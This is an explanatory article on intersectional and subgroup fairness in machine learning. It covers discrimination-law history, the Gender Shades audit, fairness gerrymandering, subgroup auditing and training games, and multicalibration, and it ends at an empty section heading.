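# Fairness across many overlapping subgroups: definitions, guarantees and the choice of which subgroups count

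## Why fairness is checked on combinations of groups

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer models treat people justly when they help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. In much of the field, researchers divide people into groups by a characteristic such as race or sex, compare how a model treats each group, and call the model fair if the differences are small. Subgroup fairness, or intersectional fairness, applies the same comparison to combinations of characteristics, such as Black women or disabled men over sixty. There are a great many of these combinations, and they overlap because each person belongs to many at once.

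### What a group guarantee promises

Most of these models are classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into two classes, or to give each person a score that someone then uses to make a decision. Protected attributes are the characteristics on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. According to *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023), European Union law on private discrimination covers racial and ethnic origin, sex, religion and belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

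Researchers mostly compare groups on one of three measures. Statistical parity requires equal rates of positive decisions, so a bank's model that approves 40% of men should approve about 40% of women, whether or not the applicants would repay. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true label whom the model labels positive. For a tool that predicts reoffending, it is the share of people who would not have reoffended whom the tool flags. Calibration applies to scores and requires that, among people with a score of v, a fraction v have the predicted outcome. For example, about six of ten people with a score of 0.6 should have it.

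Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, write the typical requirement in one line:

|m(G) − m(everyone)| < ε, for every group G

Here m is the chosen measure of the model's behaviour, m(G) is its value among the members of G, and ε is a small tolerance. The formula does not specify which groups are on the list.

Each m(G) is an average, so constraining it guarantees nothing to any one member of the group. The bank can reach its 40% for women by approving every woman under thirty-five and hardly any older ones. This satisfies statistical parity between the sexes, although a woman of sixty has almost no chance of approval. Some researchers have therefore tried to define fairness person by person, for instance by requiring a model to treat similar people similarly. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues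 (2018) note that such definitions mean far more to the individual but seem to need strong assumptions, such as who counts as similar. By contrast, anyone with the data can check a group average without assuming anything about the population. The paper proposes checking averages over many smaller groups as a compromise.

### An older problem in discrimination law

Concern about combinations of groups predates the models. Before 1970, General Motors employed one Black woman at its St. Louis assembly plant, as a janitor. The company kept women off most of the assembly line until May 1970. Some women worked in the cushion room, making seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. The company hired 17 Black women for production work in 1970 and 1971, none in 1972, and 137 in 1973. Near the end of 1973, 155 of the plant's roughly 8,500 workers were Black women, who made up nearly 22% of the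 metropolitan area's population. In January 1974, during a recession, the company laid off more than 2,000 people under a last-hired, first-fired rule. The layoffs covered workers hired after May 1968, including every Black woman except the janitor. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit gave these facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977).

Five of the women had sued on behalf of Black women as a class. They lost in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). The judge found no past sex discrimination that the seniority system could perpetuate, because the company had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, and thought the race claim belonged with another suit against the same employer. The judge held that the women could plead "race discrimination,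 sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both", and feared the creation of many new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, but it upheld the result on the seniority system because the Supreme Court had since ruled in favour of neutral seniority rules.

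The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), she argued that courts considered race and sex only one at a time. In her account, white women's experience sets the limits of sex discrimination and Black men's sets the limits of race discrimination, so the law protects a Black woman only where her experience coincides with one or the other. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination is also combining race and sex, since the employer may treat both white women and Black men well, yet Crenshaw found no court that had rejected such a claim for combining the two.

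Not every court followed the St. Louis ruling. Crenshaw cites a 1980 federal appeals court ruling that the Civil Rights Act protects Black women specifically as Black women. Roy and colleagues report that the European Court of Justice has mostly avoided the issue and once resisted treating intersectional discrimination as a special type, but that Spain passed a law in 2022 that covers it explicitly.

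A narrower group may match the actual complaint more closely, but there is less data to prove it. This difficulty, which later arose in machine learning, appears in another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. The plaintiff, a Black woman, said the company had passed her over for promotion. The court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove her case from statistics on Black women alone. They held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs. But promoting two Black women would have brought them up to their expected share, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

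### Gender Shades

The audit that brought this concern into machine learning dealt with faces. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing test sets consisted mainly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by skin type, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, because racial categories vary between countries and the people within one category can look very different. The error rates, in per cent, were these in 2017:

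| Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Almost all of Face++'s errors on darker faces were errors on women, and the program did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. An auditor who looked only at skin type would have found a 16.5% error rate for darker faces and might have concluded that the program had trouble with dark skin in general. Across the three programs, darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the test set but at least 61% of the errors.

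Worse photographs from the African parliaments could in principle have produced this pattern, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa. Its portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included every skin type. Microsoft's program classified all the South African men and lighter-skinned women correctly but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

These figures are out of date, because *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months and cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. Later audits also found gaps between groups. In *Saving Face* (2020), they were notably larger for Clarifai, whose gender classifier no one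 had publicly audited before, than for Microsoft or Amazon. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) used portraits of cricketers from eight countries and found that Face++ had a gap between men and women of up to 38.5 points in the Global South, compared with at most 10 in the Global North.

Auditors can also cross protected attributes with other features of the data, and the accuracy they find for the worst subgroup depends on which attributes they record. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested research models rather than commercial products, combining demographic attributes with visual conditions such as illumination and image quality. One model was right on 92.34% of faces overall and on 65.91% in its worst subgroup.

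### When single attributes show nothing at all

In *Gender Shades*, the separate figures for sex and skin type showed a disparity but understated it. Such figures can also miss a disparity completely. Kearns and colleagues give an example, illustrated here with 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of two races and two sexes. The model accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else.

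| Accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

In the table, the acceptance rate is 50% for each race and for each sex, so the model has marginal fairness, which means fairness on one protected attribute at a time. But each intersectional cell, the people who share one value of each attribute, has an acceptance rate of either 0% or 100%, so the model violates statistical parity across these cells by the largest possible amount.

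False positive rates can also be equal across races and across sexes while differing between the combined groups. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in each cell are unqualified. The model accepts all 50 unqualified Black men and all 50 unqualified white women, but none of the other unqualified people. The false positive rate is then 50% for each race and each sex, and again 0% or 100% in every cell. Calibration has a similar problem. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.5, and the predicted outcome happens to all Black men and all white women and to no one else. The score is exactly calibrated for each race and each sex but wrong in all four cells.

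Acceptance depends on the two attributes jointly and on neither alone. Checking pairs of attributes can miss the same problem when there are three. For example, a model could accept anyone for whom exactly one or all three of the descriptions "Black", "female" and "over forty" hold. If the eight combinations of race, sex and age contain equal numbers of people, every group defined by one or two attributes has an acceptance rate of 50%, but each group defined by all three has a rate of 0% or 100%.

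Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. They found that standard learning methods applied to real data can produce similar violations unintentionally, although a person would write such a rule only on purpose.

### How many subgroups there are

The judge in St. Louis was right at least about the arithmetic of permutation and combination. With d protected attributes of two values each, there are 2^d cells that specify every attribute. An auditor will usually also want to check broader groups, such as all women or all Black people over forty. Each attribute can then take either value or be left unspecified, which gives 3^d combinations. Leaving every attribute unspecified describes the whole population, so there are 3^d − 1 groups to check. For race and sex, that makes eight groups: the four cells plus Black people,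 white people, men and women. For ten attributes, there are 1,024 cells and 59,048 groups. A data set of 10,000 people would then have fewer than ten people per cell on average, and in practice some cells would be empty.

Real attributes often have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues consider a European case with three binary attributes (such as whether someone is non-white, cisgender or in a same-sex relationship), three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 combinations. If any attribute may be left unspecified, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 13 − 1 = 14,039 groups. They think 2,592 may be too low, because it leaves out age and Europe has more than nine ethnic groups. Discrimination against some of the narrow groups is well known; the paper's examples are Hungarian Roma looking for housing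 and French people of Maghrebi descent looking for work.

No useful model could be fair to every possible set of people. Any classifier that makes mistakes has an error rate of 100% on the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues use this argument to reject the requirement, which they compare to overfitting, the error of fitting a model to the accidents of one data set. Under statistical parity, even a perfect classifier would fail, because it accepts nobody in the set of people it rejects. Sets of one person are no better because, as Himmelreich and colleagues point out, a classifier's accuracy on a single individual is always either 0 or 1.

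So someone has to fix the collection of subgroups, usually written G, before looking at the model's mistakes, and leave out most sets of people. The rules that define the subgroups also can't be too flexible. With enough recorded detail about each person, a complex enough rule can pick out exactly the people the model got wrong, which makes the fairness requirement impossible to meet again.

Researchers disagree about which subgroups belong in G. In *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, Gohar and Cheng (2023) conclude that the competing definitions differ mainly in how they find and limit the subgroups, and warn that an arbitrary limit can repeat the gerrymandering it was meant to stop. Kearns and colleagues include the groups that a chosen family of simple rules can describe. Other researchers insist on every combination of protected attribute values, however small the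 group, or on groups with enough data to support a finding. Still others want groups with some social or legal meaning, and some doubt that comparing subgroups captures what Crenshaw meant by intersectionality.

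## Equal error rates across a structured class of subgroups

Kearns and colleagues define subgroups using rules that refer only to protected attributes. A rule might be a conjunction, such as "female and over forty", or a linear threshold function, which multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and includes everyone whose total is above a cut-off. Another team independently proposed the same approach for calibrated scores and called it multicalibration.

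### The case against a list

Anyone who lists the groups by hand has to guess which ones a model will harm. Records of past discrimination help, but they cover only the harms that somebody noticed, and a new model can make mistakes that no employer or bank ever made. A list can also shift harm onto the groups left off it. A learning algorithm minimises total error subject to its constraints, and the solution with the lowest error may meet the constraints for listed groups by treating unlisted groups worse, which is called fairness gerrymandering.

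Naming attributes takes less foresight than naming groups. Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's hate-speech policy, as ProPublica reported it in 2017. The policy protected race, sex, religious affiliation and several other attributes, and any group defined by a combination of them, so it covered Black women without listing them separately.

The approach also keeps the practical advantage of group averages, because an auditor needs only each person's protected attributes, the model's decision and, for error rates, the true label. A credit-scoring company could keep all its other data secret, including the fact that those data exist.

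### Group size times deviation

For statistical parity, the requirement is:

Pr(g) × |Pr(accepted) − Pr(accepted | g)| ≤ γ, for every group g in G

The first factor is the group's share of the population, or its mass. The second is the gap between the overall acceptance rate and the group's own rate. The designer chooses the tolerance γ (gamma).

For false positives, it is:

Pr(g and truly negative) × |FPR − FPR in g| ≤ γ, for every group g in G

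FPR is the false positive rate. The mass now counts only members whose true label is negative, because only they can be false positives.

In the earlier example, the model accepts only Black men and white women. Black men are a quarter of the applicants, and their acceptance rate of 100% is 50 points above the overall rate, so their violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The other three race-gender groups have the same violation. Black applicants as a whole are half of the pool and are accepted at the overall rate, so their violation is 0.5 × 0 = 0. In the false positive version of the example, half of each race-gender group is unqualified, so unqualified Black men are an eighth of all applicants and the violation is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

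These numbers look small because the product can never exceed 0.25. It reaches that maximum when the model accepts half the population and the group consists of exactly the people it accepts. In the example, that group is Black men and white women together. No single conjunction describes this group, so an auditor who searches only conjunctions will report 0.125.

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prove in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that the product also equals the difference between the group's share of the accepted and its share of the rejected, multiplied by the acceptance rate and the rejection rate. Black men are half of the accepted and none of the rejected, which again gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

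The formula multiplies each gap by the group's mass because rates measured in small groups are unreliable. Suppose an auditor has records on 10,000 people. In a group of ten, the measured acceptance rate can easily be 30 points off by chance, so an auditor who checked thousands of such groups would find large gaps even if the model's true rates were equal across groups. Multiplying the 30-point error by the group's mass of 0.001 reduces it to 0.0003.

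The weighting protects small groups less because it allows them larger gaps. With γ at 0.01, a group that makes up half the population may differ from the overall rate by 2 percentage points, a group that makes up a tenth by 10 points, and one that makes up a fiftieth by 50. A group with less than 1% of the population cannot violate the requirement however the model treats it. In the false positive version, a group's weight also depends on how many of its members have negative labels. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group have negative labels, the same gap in false positive rates counts four times as much for the first group.

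### How much data the guarantee needs

A family of rules can define millions of groups, or infinitely many, but an auditor has only one data set. The amount of data the auditor needs depends on how flexible the family is, which learning theorists measure by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of points that the rules can divide in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane can divide three points in all eight ways if the points do not lie in a row, but there is no set of four points that they can divide in all sixteen ways. For instance, no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two, which is also why no linear threshold on race and sex can pick out Black men and white women together. Lines on a plane therefore have VC dimension 3, and linear threshold functions of d attributes have VC dimension d + 1.

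Kearns and colleagues show that, with m records, the measured violation is close to the true one for all groups and all candidate models at once. The error is at most of the order of

√( (VC(models) + VC(groups)) × log m / m )

apart from a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. The number of groups does not appear. Going from 10 to 20 yes-or-no attributes raises the number of cells from 1,024 to more than a million, but it only roughly doubles the data needed for a given precision. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data.

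This bounds only the product of mass and deviation, so it does not let an auditor know the acceptance rate in each of a million cells, most of which may be empty. Worst-case bounds of this kind are also loose.

### Auditing as prediction

An auditor with enough data still has to find a group for which the fairness constraint is violated. A computer can check every group when there are few, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is equivalent to a well-known problem, weak agnostic learning. In agnostic learning, an algorithm looks for the rule in a given family that best predicts some labels, without assuming that any rule predicts them perfectly. "Weak" means it only has to do somewhat better than a coin flip whenever some rule in the family can.

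The auditor uses the model's own decisions as labels and tries to predict them from protected attributes alone. If the model accepts half of everyone and treats all groups in the family alike, no rule in the family predicts its decisions better than chance. If a group is violated, a rule based on that group does better. For the 400 applicants, the rule "accepted if a Black man, otherwise rejected" is right about all 100 Black men, all 100 Black women and all 100 white men, and wrong about the 100 white women. Its accuracy is 75%, or 25 points better than a coin flip. That gain is exactly twice the violation of 0.125, and the factor of two holds for every group when the overall acceptance rate is one half. For a group with an unusually low acceptance rate, such as Black women, the auditor reverses the rule, predicting rejection for members and acceptance for everyone else.

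Conversely, a good predictor of the decisions yields a harmed or favoured group, with a violation at least half as large as the predictor's gain over chance. Suppose a rule predicts the decisions 25 points better than chance. Part of this gain comes from the people for whom the rule predicts acceptance, and the rest from those for whom it predicts rejection, so at least one of these two sets must account for half the gain or more. That set is a group whose acceptance rate differs from the overall rate, with a violation of at least 0.125. For false positives, the same argument applies to the people with negative true labels.

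The equivalence holds separately for each distribution of data. So if a standard method such as logistic regression predicts the decisions well on a particular data set, it will also work as an auditor on that data set. Kearns and colleagues rely on this in their experiments.

### When the search is intractable

Because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, which theorists had long known to be hard, auditing is hard too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are distributions of data on which no algorithm can audit in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is true when subgroups are defined by linear threshold functions, and even when they are defined by simple conjunctions of yes-or-no attributes.

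The result concerns the worst case, and real populations may be easier to audit. In *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) studied attributes that follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Better learning algorithms exist for such data, but the earlier equivalence could not use them because it relies on weak learners. Strengthening a weak learner usually involves reweighting the data, which may then no longer be Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the size of the group. Among groups of the same size, the violation is a linear function of the prediction error, so an auditor can solve the learning problem for a series of sizes and keep the group with the largest violation.

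This gave them the first algorithm with a proven polynomial running time for a non-trivial case, although the time rises steeply as the auditor asks for more precision. The case covers only linear thresholds whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, and each of these groups contains exactly half the population. For linear thresholds in general, Hsu and colleagues found that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful answer even on Gaussian data, under an assumption also used in cryptography. This holds even if the algorithm only has to report whether a harmed group exists.

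This is only a very partial answer to the hardness result, because race and sex do not follow a bell curve and a minority makes up less than half the population. Hsu and colleagues consider conjunctions more natural for auditing and suggest them for future work.

### Training as a game

An audit only finds the problem. To train a fair model, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two players, a Learner that chooses models and an Auditor that chooses groups. The payoff, which the Learner tries to keep low and the Auditor tries to raise, is:

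error of the model + Σ λ(g) × (violation on g − γ)

The sum runs over the groups, and λ(g) is the penalty that the Auditor places on group g. The penalties can total at most a fixed budget C. The family may contain infinitely many rules, but they pick out only finitely many different groups in a data set of n people, so the game is finite.

Finding each player's best move is a learning problem. The Auditor solves the auditing problem to find the group with the largest violation, then puts the whole penalty on that group, or applies no penalty if every group is within the tolerance. The Learner trains an ordinary classifier on reweighted data. If the penalised group has too many false positives, the reweighting makes a false positive count more for its members and slightly less for everyone else.

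The solution is an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. The Learner's equilibrium strategy is usually a mixture of models. The system draws one at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers. A solution always exists, because a model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies every constraint. At an approximate equilibrium, the mixture has nearly the lowest error the constraints allow, and no group's violation exceeds γ by much more than 1/C.

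The algorithm has two versions, which differ in how the players reach the equilibrium. In the first, the Learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader. In each round it adds random noise to the losses accumulated so far and picks the model that would have done best against them, while the Auditor responds to the resulting mixture of models. The noise keeps the Learner from swinging predictably between extremes, and Kearns and colleagues prove that the average of the moves comes close to equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds. That number can still be large. For 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, their formula gives about 6.6 million rounds, each of which trains many models.

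The second version uses Fictitious Play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. It needs no noise and trains one model and one auditing rule per round. Its guarantee is weaker because the players are proven to reach equilibrium only in the limit, with no bound on the number of rounds. Kearns and colleagues chose this version for their experiments because it is simpler and faster.

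Both guarantees assume that each player can solve its learning problem perfectly, which the hardness result rules out in general. In practice, both players use linear regression instead.

### The 2018 experiments

The main test used Communities and Crime, a public data set that combines 1990 census data with police and crime statistics for 1,994 US communities. The model predicted from 122 features whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. Kearns and colleagues treated 18 features as protected, mostly the population shares and average incomes of racial groups, and used every linear threshold function of these to define a subgroup. Each data point is a community rather than a person, so a false positive is a community that the model wrongly labels as high in crime.

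With no fairness constraint, the error was about 12% and the worst violation the Auditor found was about 0.025. When the algorithm removed all the unfairness the Auditor could detect, the error rose to about 21%, compared with 30% for a model that always predicts low crime. Most runs had stabilized after about 8,000 rounds.

The evidence that the method works comes from these measurements, since the theory guarantees little about them. The penalty budget C was 10, so the theorem allows violations of roughly 0.1 above the tolerance, four times the unconstrained model's violation. The figures also come from the same communities the algorithm was trained on. If the unstated constant in the sampling bound is about one, the bound permits an error of about 0.7 for a data set and models of this size, on a scale with a maximum of 0.25.

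*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to four data sets. It compared the algorithm with an earlier one that equalises false positive rates only for single attributes, and audited both for subgroup violations.

| Data set | Records | Protected attributes | Did the algorithm converge? | Was marginal fairness enough? |
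|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Yes | No |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Yes | Nearly |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | No | No |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Less clearly | No |

On Communities and Crime, the violation fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005 while the error rose from 12% to 16%. For a group whose truly low-crime communities make up a tenth of all the records, this shrinks a 26-point gap in false positive rates to less than 5 points. Removing most of the unfairness thus added fairly little error, but removing the rest added a lot. On the Student data, the algorithm removed all detected unfairness while raising the error by 2 points. The single-attribute method raised the error by more than 3 points and got the violation no lower than 0.002.

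These comparisons support the claim that harm moves to groups outside the list. Training for marginal fairness usually reduced the subgroup violations too, but by less than training for subgroup fairness did. The Student data showed no clear relation between marginal and subgroup fairness. Having few protected attributes does not guarantee that marginal fairness is enough. It seemed to be enough on Law School, but Adult has even fewer protected attributes and showed a large difference.

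Adult was also the hardest case for the algorithm, which was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. Kearns and colleagues argue that it is still useful there for generating candidate models, from which people can choose a compromise between error and fairness.

The weak point in all these results is the Auditor. It is a heuristic, so any violation it finds is real, but it may miss a worse one, and then the model looks fairer than it is. Kearns and colleagues checked this on Communities and Crime by protecting only two attributes, the percentages of white and of Black residents. Each subgroup then has the form

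a × white + b × Black ≥ 0

and they could try 400 pairs of weights a and b, one after another. At the start, 61% of these groups had violations above 0.02 and the worst was 0.028. Mostly white communities had the higher false positive rate. By the seventh round the bias had switched to mostly Black communities, and by the thirteenth it had switched back. The swings then shrank, and after 1,301 rounds no group's violation reached 0.0028. That is reassuring for two attributes, but the same exhaustive check is impossible for 18.

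### Later tests

The fairness toolkit AIF360 now includes GerryFair, the code for the Fictitious Play version, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias. Two recent studies used the method as a baseline, and both found problems.

In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of the method for statistical parity, since the released code covers only false positives and false negatives. They also used Communities and Crime, but made each of 18 protected attributes binary. This gives 262,144 possible cells, of which 1,180 contained any communities, and all but five of those held at most 1% of the records. On two data sets with few, well-filled cells, the method did about as well as its main competitors. On Communities and Crime, it was less fair on single attributes than Kim and colleagues'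 new method.

That finding is weak evidence against the 2018 definition, because the new version compared only complete cells. A single-attribute group is a union of many cells, and tiny violations in those cells add up if they are all in the same direction. In the original definition, single-attribute groups are linear threshold groups, so the Auditor is supposed to check them directly. The result does show that mass weighting is risky when the collection contains only small groups.

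The test by Němeček and colleagues is more damaging because it concerns the Auditor. They replaced the regression heuristic with mixed-integer optimisation, a systematic search that can, given enough time, prove that no worse group exists. They took random samples of 50,000 people from five data sets, based on a 2018 US Census survey of California, and searched for the linear threshold group with the largest violation of statistical parity. Within 10,000 seconds, the solver consistently found groups with notably larger violations than GerryFair did. It usually did so on the full data sets too, the largest of which had about 379,000 people. GerryFair can therefore pass a model as fair when a group in its own collection violates the requirement.

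The solver had an advantage because it started from GerryFair's answer or from a logistic regression. This hardly weakens the result, because anyone can check a violation once the group has been identified. But finding no harmed group does not prove that none exists, since, as Hsu and colleagues had warned, such solvers are fast partly because they use shortcuts and rounding. In this study, the solver also reached its time limit before proving that the linear threshold groups it found were the worst.

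Němeček and colleagues then used the same search to train models, with a tolerance of 0.01 on four of the data sets and 0.005 on the fifth. On the public health coverage data, GerryFair was less accurate than the new method and exceeded the tolerance even in training. The new method stayed within the tolerance in training, and its violations on fresh data were mostly less than one and a half times the limit. The experiments also confirmed one idea behind the original game, that training has to deal only with the groups an auditor finds. The public coverage data allow more than 56 million conjunctions, but no training run on any data set needed constraints on more than 47 groups.

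The study also prints one of the linear threshold groups that the solver found, in data on travel time to work. Someone belongs to it if

0.39x₁ + 0.49x₂ − 0.28x₃ + 0.18x₄ − 1.00x₅ − 0.23x₆ − 0.23x₇ − 0.22x₈ − 0.39x₉ − 0.56x₁₀ − 0.24x₁₁ − 0.05x₁₂ − 0.55x₁₃ − 1.00x₁₄ − 1.00x₁₅ − 0.80x₁₆ − 0.93x₁₇ − 1.00x₁₈ ≥ −1.12

Each x is a protected characteristic on a scale from 0 to 1, and many simply record whether a person belongs to one category of an attribute. If only characteristics 2, 5 and 9 applied to someone, the sum would be 0.49 − 1.00 − 0.39 = −0.90, and that person would be in the group. With characteristic 14 in place of 9, the sum would be −1.51, and the person would not be in the group. A computer can easily sort a whole population this way, but it is hard to say who the members are or what they have in common.

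Kearns and colleagues wanted a simple family of rules partly so that people would have some intuitive idea of what the subgroups represent. Linear threshold functions are simple in the sense the sampling bound requires, but with 18 terms they are hard to interpret. When the solver searched only conjunctions in the same data, the worst group was "female and white".

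## Accurate scores for every subgroup that can be computed

Nobody could name the 18-term group that Němeček and colleagues' solver found, but a model can still treat its members badly. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes protecting such groups by requiring a model's scores to be calibrated on every sufficiently large subgroup that a computer could have identified efficiently from the data, whether or not the subgroup has a name or involves race or sex.

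### What the data could have shown

Suppose a lender scores mortgage applicants on their chance of repaying, and people in one community are poorer than average, so only 30% of them repay. If distinguishing among applicants elsewhere is more profitable, the lender's learning algorithm may give everyone in this community a score of 0.3. These scores are calibrated for the community as a whole, but an applicant there who would almost certainly repay also gets 0.3 and is refused the loan.

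Calibrating the scores for the reliable applicants as well would solve the problem, but scores can't be calibrated for every possible set of people, because no limited sample contains enough information to predict each person's chances perfectly. To set a limit, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who arrives once the outcomes are known and points to a set of people who did better than their scores. The learning algorithm may have missed these people's potential, or they may just have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask whether anyone could have picked out the set beforehand. If a simple rule does so, such as "self-employed, no debts and over forty", the algorithm should have detected the set, but it could not have done so if only the outcomes distinguish these people from everyone else.

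The subgroup collection G therefore contains every subgroup that a chosen family of computations can pick out and that makes up at least a minimum share of the population. The family might be all conjunctions of four attributes, or all decision trees up to a certain depth. A richer family gives a stronger guarantee. Unlike the rules in Kearns and colleagues' method, these computations can use anything on record about a person, not just protected attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see a legal advantage in this, because singling out groups by sensitive attributes is illegal in some contexts.

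### The definition

A person's true probability here means the chance of the outcome given everything the algorithm knows about that person. Multicalibration requires:

|v − average true probability of the people in g with score v| ≤ α, for every group g in G and every score v

The designer chooses the tolerance α. The condition may fail for up to a fraction α of each group's members, because some scores will be given to only a few of them.

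A weaker requirement, now usually called multiaccuracy, is that the average score in each group should be close to the group's average true probability. This still allows arbitrary treatment. If everyone in a group has a true probability of one half, a model could give half of them a score of 1 and the other half 0, and the average would be exactly right. Calibration rules this out because the people with a score of 1 would have the outcome only half the time.

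Unlike Kearns and colleagues' definition, which weights violations by group size, multicalibration applies the same α to a group with 2% of the population as to one with 50%, provided both reach the minimum size. It doesn't protect groups below that minimum.

### Correcting one subgroup at a time

The algorithm starts with a score of 0.5 for everyone, or with the scores of an existing model. It sorts the scores into narrow bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each subgroup and each band, it compares the average score of the members in that band with the share of them who had the outcome. If the two differ by too much, it shifts those members' scores by the difference. It repeats this until no subgroup has a band that needs correcting, then replaces each score with the average score in its band.

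Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a certain subgroup and has a score of 0.3, but half of these people have the outcome. The algorithm raises their scores to 0.5. For those with the outcome, the squared error falls from 0.7² = 0.49 to 0.25. For those without it, the error rises from 0.3² = 0.09 to 0.25. The average for these people falls from 0.29 to 0.25, which is a drop of 0.04, or the square of the gap of 0.2. Since they are a tenth of the population, the mean squared error of the whole model falls by

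0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004

In general, a correction lowers the mean squared error by the share of people it affects times the square of the gap.

Because subgroups overlap, raising the scores of women over forty also changes the scores of some Black women, and can spoil an earlier correction. The algorithm can still make at most 62 corrections as large as the one above, because every correction lowers the mean squared error, which is at most 0.25 when everyone has a score of 0.5 and can never fall below zero.

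The maximum number of corrections depends on how small a correction can be. Suppose that α and the band width are both 0.1, and that every subgroup contains at least a tenth of the population. The algorithm ignores any band that holds less than α times the band width, here 1%, of a subgroup, so each correction affects at least 0.1% of the population. If the estimated rates were exact, each correction would close a gap of at least 0.1 and lower the error by at least 0.001 × 0.1² = 0.00001, so there could be at most 25,000 corrections. The proof allows for errors in the estimated rates, which makes the bound sixteen times larger, but the bound does not depend on the number of subgroups.

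In the example of the 400 applicants, everyone has a score of 0.5, and the outcome happens to all the Black men and white women and to nobody else. If G contains only the two races and the two sexes, the algorithm changes nothing. If G also contains the four combinations of race and sex, the algorithm finds a gap of 0.5 in each combination and makes four corrections. Each correction lowers the error by 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625, so together they reduce it from 0.25 to zero.

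The number of subgroups affects the running time because the algorithm has to find the ones that need correcting. Checking them one by one takes time proportional to their number, and any faster search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the same hard problem as auditing for equal error rates.

The algorithm can also end up correcting errors that appear in the sample only by chance, because it uses earlier answers from the same records to decide what to check next. To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used techniques from differential privacy, which adds noise to answers about a data set so that no single person's record affects them much. They proved that the corrections then also hold for people outside the sample, without fresh data at every step.

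### Why accuracy need not suffer

The same argument shows that multicalibration need not make a model less accurate. If the algorithm starts from an existing model, each correction can only lower the squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any set of models, correcting the best one in this way yields a multicalibrated model whose mean squared error is less than 6α above the best model's. By contrast, Kearns and colleagues' model became much less accurate when they removed all the detected differences in false positive rates.

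With α at 0.01, the allowance of 6α is 0.06, which is substantial when a model that always predicts 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. The corrected model is also more complex than the original, because it adds a list of corrections, each with its own membership rule. Finally, the developer might have improved the original model by training it on the records used for the corrections, a possibility the theorem does not cover.

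### Calibration against equal error rates

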